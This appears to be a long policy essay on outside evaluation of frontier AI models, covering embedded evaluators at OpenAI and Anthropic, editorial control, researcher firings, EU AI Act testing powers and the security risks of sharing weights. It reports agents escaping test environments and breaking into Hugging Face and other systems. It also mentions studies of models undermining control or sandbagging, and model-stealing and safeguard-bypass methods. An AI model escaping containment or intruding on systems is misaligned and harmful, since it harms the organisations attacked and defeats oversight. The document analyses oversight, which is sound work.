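In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some severe risks come from a company's own use of a model before release. These risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

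The investigation of the break-in also depended heavily on its host, OpenAI. According to Reuters, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, first had two days at the company. They eventually had six days over three visits, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

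On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said soon afterwards that they should have "editorial independence".

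Later that month, OpenAI set out its own principles for assessors, which include time for the company to fix a problem before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit, and software companies have long asked for the same. But it needs a deadline, because otherwise a slow repair can postpone publication indefinitely.

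In mid-September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and have since run a joint business group, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release. Anthropic also pays Faculty directly for its evaluation work. It justified this by citing the urgency of the work, and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

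Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty's parent company could lose business unrelated to evaluation because of a harsh report. Faculty may well do careful work, but readers can't see whether that risk affected the wording. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

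### Negotiating control

In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

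Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies don't rule out the sources' account, because one source said that Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, and OpenAI can affect what readers learn through redactions alone.

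Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the outcome on 15 October. Outsiders would see evidence that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish and would publish their reasoned conclusions about it.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, which Reuters describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic has to approve |
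| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights afterwards. METR is in the third tier, and six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design).

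Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. METR's embedded team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Withholding the architecture could still limit what METR can conclude, since it would hide a feature like Astra's looped layers.

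Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company without a veto can still remove a great deal, as Anthropic did in November, and readers know how much it removed only because METR could tell them.

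### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with this person on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the investigation began after a September article about Astra's design.

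The researchers deny the leak. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his belief that they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

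OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust was significant and went beyond what the three researchers had mentioned in their public letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details.

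Outsiders can't decide between these accounts because the known facts are compatible with both a real leak of trade secrets and an employer using its confidentiality rules against critics. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to say nothing more, but its silence leaves other employees unsure what is allowed.

That uncertainty can do damage whichever account is true. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was going on. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it in a private interview. An evaluator who interviews all ten will almost certainly hear of it. If fear lowers each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator will hear of it only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

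In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and continue supporting open discussion with other safety researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes their further request for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, so that nobody has to guess. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would be a small burden for OpenAI and would help legitimate secrecy as much as openness.

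### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four focus more on how models behave and whether safeguards work than on what dangerous skills models have. Their terms still matter for capability claims because, for example, a test for sandbagging depends on the same training records and reasoning traces.

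Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, and whether training encourages this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or because of security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest which employees to speak to, but OpenAI makes the final choice.

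Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having to answer for rumours, but an employee's awkward disclosure may have no effect on the report if the company declines to confirm it and no document proves it. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

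Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its review of OpenAI in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access to transcripts and several models. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can request further access and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

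Transluce faces one restriction more serious than the redactions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If OpenAI withheld a model from the public because it behaved badly, Transluce's results on that model would stay private too. The public record would cover only models that OpenAI had considered fit to release. This would filter the results in the same way as in the example of the 100 evaluations, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

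METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and assess how well the company monitors its models. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. Goodfire studies the internals of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than to an external evaluator.

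| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication | What readers can learn about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI approves the text and can block conclusions that rest on non-public information | That these terms applied |
| Frontier Risk Report | Most capable internal models, information on monitoring and internal use | No veto; companies can redact or leave | Redactions METR considers highly relevant, but no departures |
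| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk teams, without model architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | That METR disputes a redaction, and the limits of its access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and claims; employees OpenAI selects | Redactions; employees' statements need an attestation or independent proof | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |
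| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and redactions that mattered |

These agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Head Topics, 2026), a reprint of an NPR report. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

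OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under September's White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He suggests that OpenAI may be retreating from that pledge, which is plausible. The pilots may also lead to more, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

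### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and those who have signed no agreement with the developer can publish without anyone's approval. These researchers provide a partial check on selection, because they can show that a model does something dangerous even if invited evaluators report only reassuring results.

Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards or request harmful material, and a safety test may require both. A developer's automatic systems may be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker, since the two can send identical requests. The researcher then risks losing the account or even being sued.

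An account ban can weaken a result without suppressing it. Suppose a researcher plans 200 attempts at a dangerous task, and the developer closes the account after 40 failures. If all 200 attempts had failed, the researcher could have stated with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1.5%. With 40 failures, the researcher can state only that it is below 7.2%. Bans are also most likely in the fields where a dangerous skill would matter most, so uninvited researchers will tend to publish the least evidence there.

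*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers' rules discourage good-faith safety research, and that companies' own researcher access programmes do not make up for this because the companies choose the participants. It proposes a legal safe harbour, in which a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. It also proposes a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. To provide this, the developer could let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or give anyone whose account it closes a reason and a fair appeal.

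Attackers could pose as researchers to get access. Vetting by a university would stop most of them, but it would also exclude capable people without an institution. An appeal procedure would be open to more people and still let the developer close suspicious accounts at once, but a month-long appeal is of little use to someone testing a model that the developer replaces every few months.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and other colleagues, proposed adding standard forms for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports on to every affected developer. The centre would help when several companies' models share a weakness. Neither proposal gives outsiders a helpful-only version of a model, its raw chain of thought or the ability to fine-tune it. Someone working under a safe harbour could publish a success that an invited evaluator had to leave out, but would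 still lack the access needed to support a strong claim that a model cannot do something.

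## What governments can demand and check

An uninvited researcher cannot make a developer hand over a helpful-only model, but a government can if the law allows it. What a government can establish depends on whether it has the power to receive documents, to test a model, or to act on the result. An official who can only read the developer's documents may notice contradictions between them, but will not find a capability that the developer missed. An institute that can only test might prove that a model can carry out an attack, but could not stop the developer from releasing it. A regulator that can block a release but cannot run tests has to rely on the developer's evidence or on whatever outsiders have found.

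The European Union has all three powers on paper. Britain and the United States have institutes that test models by agreement with developers, and American state laws mainly give officials access to documents.

### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

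*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission request the documents a developer must already draw up, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Developers already send the AI Office their safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents, according to guidance from the Commission. With a formal request, however, the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. METR had no such penalty to rely on when it took OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 on trust.

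*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The article does not require the Commission to suspect a breach before investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

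In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission lists broad powers: it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or order the developer to withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* adds fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing it access to a model.

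The largest possible fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, equals about 11 days of sales, or less than four days of current sales if the company's turnover has tripled since the year on which the Commission bases the fine. A fast-growing developer might therefore find that fine easier to bear than a month's delay to an important model, so the power to keep a model off the market is a stronger threat.

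### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not specify that outsiders must take part. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests, and to give those evaluators appropriate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

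As Charnock and colleagues point out, "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code does not define what any of these involves. They try to fill that gap with their access levels, AL1 to AL3. Without agreed definitions, a developer that provides a helpful-only model through an interface and another that provides activations and gradients can both claim to have given appropriate access.

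The Code also lets a signatory do without external evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early enough and failed to find anyone qualified.

The exception for similar models has a weakness, because the developer's own tests help decide whether it applies. Suppose a new model scores 52 on a test of cyberattacks and its predecessor scored 50, but better elicitation would raise the new model to 75 and the old one only to 55. The developer could honestly conclude that the two are similar and skip the outside test that might have revealed the difference. The exception for developers that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one is easier to defend, because only a few dozen organisations do this work. But a developer that offers evaluators four days and strict publication terms will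 more often fail to find one than a developer that offers a month.

These terms help explain a disagreement about what European law requires. NPR reported that the Act recommends external evaluators but does not oblige developers to use them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described their use as an obligation under the Act. NPR's account is closer to the Act's wording, while Virkkunen's describes what signatories have promised. A company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it has evaluated its models adequately.

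OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than the 20 the Code suggests. This does not prove a breach, because the figure is a guide and SecureBio was not the only outside tester. The Commission could use Article 91 to ask OpenAI why it considered four days enough.

### What a European evaluation can include

Article 92 required the Commission to adopt detailed rules for how such evaluations would work. It did so on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can request far more access than developers usually grant, including the model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working. It can ask for the same access as an employee, or more, as long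 as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. Its evaluators could therefore use white-box methods that outsiders can rarely use on closed models.

The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how much output the interface must handle per second. This sounds like a minor detail, but slow access can ruin a test. Suppose evaluators want to make five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its whole budget, that comes to

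71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens.

The test would take 205 days at 1,000 tokens per second. The evaluators would need more than 7,300 tokens per second to finish in 20 business days, running the test day and night for four weeks. A developer could grant access to the right model and still make the test impossible by limiting the model's speed, so the regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

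Another provision lets the Commission require a developer to stop logging the Commission's tests, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. It could also learn which dangers worry the Commission and prepare only for those. Private testers seldom have this protection, since they send their questions through the developer's systems.

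Independence is harder to arrange. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all worked with leading developers in that time. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission would have to explain why their ties were acceptable, or choose experts with less experience of unreleased models. Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence.

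The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be both an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act. A test that reveals a dangerous capability would therefore not be enough for an interim ban if the developer had met all its obligations.

### The Commission's first requests

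The Commission began by requesting documents. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

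Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The Commission did not send requests to some leading developers because it had already been in close contact with them. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

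The Commission has not published how many developers it asked about safety, or their names. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that this figure is for a separate set of questions about copyright and training data.

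The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. It asked both companies about them in October and sent more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

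A company cannot report an incident that it has not noticed, which limits what a request for documents can achieve. A threat of fines will not change this, though it might make a company search its records more thoroughly. Anthropic did such a search when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So far, the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information in these cases, although it has had the rules for testing a model since the summer.

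This cautious start is understandable, since the Commission prefers technical discussions with developers and should ask for existing evidence before it repeats the work. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months will determine whether developers treat the Code as a serious obligation or a voluntary gesture. If the Commission never tests a model, developers will learn that a convincing written reply is enough.

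### Models still in testing

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubted whether the Act covered the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had raised the question in October.

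Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes some sense, because an agent attacking a real company is acting outside the test environment, whatever its developer intended. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

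If the law goes no further than the official's interpretation, the Commission's deepest access may come too late. Tests can influence a release only if they happen before it, and some severe risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Under this interpretation, the Commission could gain authority only after a model escaped, too late to help prevent the escape.

Even before release, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and in an emergency the Commission can stop a model from reaching the market. But it is uncertain whether the Commission can demand access to the weights of a model that a company is still testing, and this will probably remain so until a court decides.

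### Testing by agreement in Britain and America

Neither Britain's AISI nor the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a legal right to access a model. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

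An agreement with a developer can give a government access that paying customers do not get. AISI has received GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers and checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Both AISI and its American counterpart have received several versions of developers' safety filters. Tests under such agreements can also take place before release, when European law may not yet apply.

The institutes cannot insist on access, however. If AISI had considered its three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 too short, it could have declined to test the model, complained, or done what it could in the time. A regulator with the Commission's powers could have set the terms of access in a binding decision.

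Voluntary testing also leaves out developers who refuse. Suppose nine of ten developers let a government institute test their models, and the tenth refuses because it expects a bad result. The institute could miss the most dangerous model, and it could not tell whether the developer refused for that reason or to protect its trade secrets.

Where test results are published also varies. The British and American institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. AISI now publishes many of its cyber results itself, but other findings, such as those from its tests of Astra's written reasoning, appear in the developer's system card. A reader who finds only a short passage in a system card has to trust that the developer has represented the institute's work fairly. The institute can correct a serious misrepresentation, but it needs the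 developer's cooperation to test its next model.

### What only the state knows

Developers usually have the information that governments want, but for nuclear weapons the reverse is partly true. Much of what a tester would need to judge whether a model's advice is correct is classified, and a developer's ordinary employees have no right to see it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about weapon design. Twenty of its answers are correct, 50 are plausible but wrong, and 30 are obviously wrong. A grader who knows only the public literature might accept the plausible answers and report a score of 70%. A government physicist with access to classified designs would report 20%. The first grader could also score a model too low by rejecting a correct idea that appears in no public source. More access to the model would correct neither mistake, because the grader would still lack the classified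 information needed to check the answers.

Experts from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier that distinguished dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The collaboration let Anthropic benefit from knowledge that the agency could not share directly.

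Intelligence services may also know which groups are trying to obtain a weapon, what equipment they have and where they are stuck. A claim that releasing a model adds little risk depends on such facts. A model that explains one difficult step adds little risk if every known group has already mastered that step, but a lot if it is the only thing holding one of them back. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and other parts of the national security community.

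The state's contribution to an evaluation is hard for anyone else to check. An agency may be able to tell a developer that a model is too dangerous, but not which answer was the problem. The developer then cannot tell whether to remove certain documents from the training data or block certain questions. It would help to clear a few of the developer's employees to see the evidence and to have a second laboratory grade the same answers.

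### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report on their models but does not give anyone access to the models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

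New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. Neither law lets officials run tests on a model. Both allow financial penalties, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but proving a statement false requires evidence from inside the company. Whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, may be the most likely source of that evidence.

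Two California bills from 2025 were meant to expand outside checking of AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that obtained a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits. A certifier could have required access as a condition of certification, but developers would have been free not to apply. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That could have helped a developer or a court judge an auditor's quality, but it would not have required developers to let auditors in.

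The federal government has relied on promises. In September 2026, President Trump presented a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This could give outsiders more access, and OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to it. But a company could claim to have kept the promise after giving its auditor only two days and a folder of documents.

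| Arrangement | Documents | Tests of the model | Action on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand them | The Commission can demand access, including an employee's level of access | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal or recall |
| AISI and CAISI | What developers agree to share | By agreement | No power to stop a release |
| California's SB 53 | Public frameworks and reports; incident reports and summaries to the state | No right to test | Financial penalties for breaking the law's duties |
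| New York's RAISE Act | Safety documents and incident reports | No right to test | Financial penalties for breaking the law's duties |
| White House accord | No legal right | A pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

### Should access be mandatory?

The best reason to make access mandatory is that developers now control the conditions of tests whose results could cost them money. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the balance of power would change only if the law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they must be. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that global competition is so fierce that companies do not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing, according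 to newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

A legal minimum for evaluation time would reduce that competitive pressure. If one developer gives evaluators 20 business days and its rival gives them four, the more careful developer loses 16 business days. Requiring 20 from both would remove that disadvantage. This works only for developers the law covers, but a law that applies to a market as large as the EU's covers most of them.

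The main practical objection is that governments may not be able to use the access. To make much use of a large model's weights, an office needs engineers who can run the model, biologists who can grade its answers and a budget for computing. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and its scientific panel includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It can also hire outside experts, but developers recruit from the same small field.

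Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and the ability to keep up. They prefer private auditors with deep access, overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This division makes sense for most tests, since a state can guarantee experts access without employing them all. It would not work for nuclear questions unless the auditors had security clearances.

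Secrecy is a problem even when a government has the skills to evaluate a model. Under the European rules, the Commission has to protect business secrets, so even an evaluation with complete access to the weights might result in a public statement of only a few lines. Readers would then have to trust an official instead of a company. The official has less money at stake but may have other reasons to play down an embarrassing result, especially if the government has already approved the model for its own use.

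Because logging can be switched off, a developer told by the Commission that its model planned a cyberattack may have no record of the test in which to look for a mistake in the harness. The regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and lets outside experts hired by the developer see most of the file. These safeguards would be much more useful if the Commission kept full transcripts of its tests and put them in the file. Otherwise the developer would have a reported result without the transcripts needed to check it, as outsiders usually do with a system card.

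Governments may also use access for political ends. Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. American institutions can attract the same suspicion, for instance when CAISI tests Chinese models. A government might also demand an unrestricted model to test whether it can help carry out cyberattacks, and then decide to use the model for its own attacks.

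Fixed triggers for access would make abuse harder. A law could require access whenever a model passes a stated level of capability, regardless of the developer's country, and limit the use of that access to the evaluation. The European rules include some protections against abuse. The Commission has to give reasons for a request, the developer can challenge the findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. But the Commission chooses which models to examine, so it would be wise to publish how it chooses before it examines the first one.

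## The security risks of deep access

The European Commission can ask a developer for a model's weights, but sharing them creates another copy that could be stolen. The developer cannot recover a stolen copy. Whoever has it can train away the model's refusals, run it without classifiers and pass it on, and the developer cannot stop them with updates or account bans.

Each additional evaluator is also another place to break into. Suppose a developer gives ten organisations deep access, and each has a 1% chance per year of letting thieves in. If these chances are independent, the developer has a

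1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

chance of a theft each year. If one of the ten is careless and has a 10% chance, the total rises to about 18%. The thieves may be state-sponsored, while the evaluator may be a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff.

This problem gets worse as models become more capable, because the same abilities make testing more important and leaks more dangerous. A developer that refuses to hand over a model that might help someone build a virus therefore has a better reason than commercial secrecy.

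### What evaluators could leak

A model's weights are its most valuable secret. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A rival can also make an approximate copy without the weights by training another model on the original's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. But anyone with a customer account can collect answers, so keeping evaluators out does little to prevent this kind of copying.

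Token probabilities reveal more than they seem to. A model calculates them from its logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. In most models, a multiplication produces the logits:

ℓ = W h.

Here h is a list of d internal values, W is a table of weights and ℓ is the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 tokens, while d, the model's width, may be only a few thousand. The lists of logits can vary in only d independent ways, however many prompts a tester sends. A tester who collects more than d lists can count those ways to find d, then work out W up to an unknown change of coordinates.

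*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that used token probabilities to recover one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. One layer is far from a working copy. A developer can also make token probabilities safer to offer by limiting which ones the interface returns. For a multiple-choice test, it could return only the scores for the letters A to D. Four scores can vary in at most four independent ways, so they reveal nothing about a model's internal width when that width is several thousand, but they still give the tester most of what the test requires.

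Evaluators also learn how to defeat a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers will find bypass methods that attackers could use. A jailbreak can be a page of text, which is much easier to leak than a file of weights. However, the developer can fix the weakness once it knows about the leak.

Information that evaluators remember is harder to control. An evaluator who has worked at two companies might accidentally reveal one company's methods to the other by asking an unusually well-informed question. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the staff evaluating it see its outputs. It also warns staff not to say that they lack access to a model, since this reveals something about which models they can access. These precautions reduce accidental leaks but would not stop an insider determined to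 share information.

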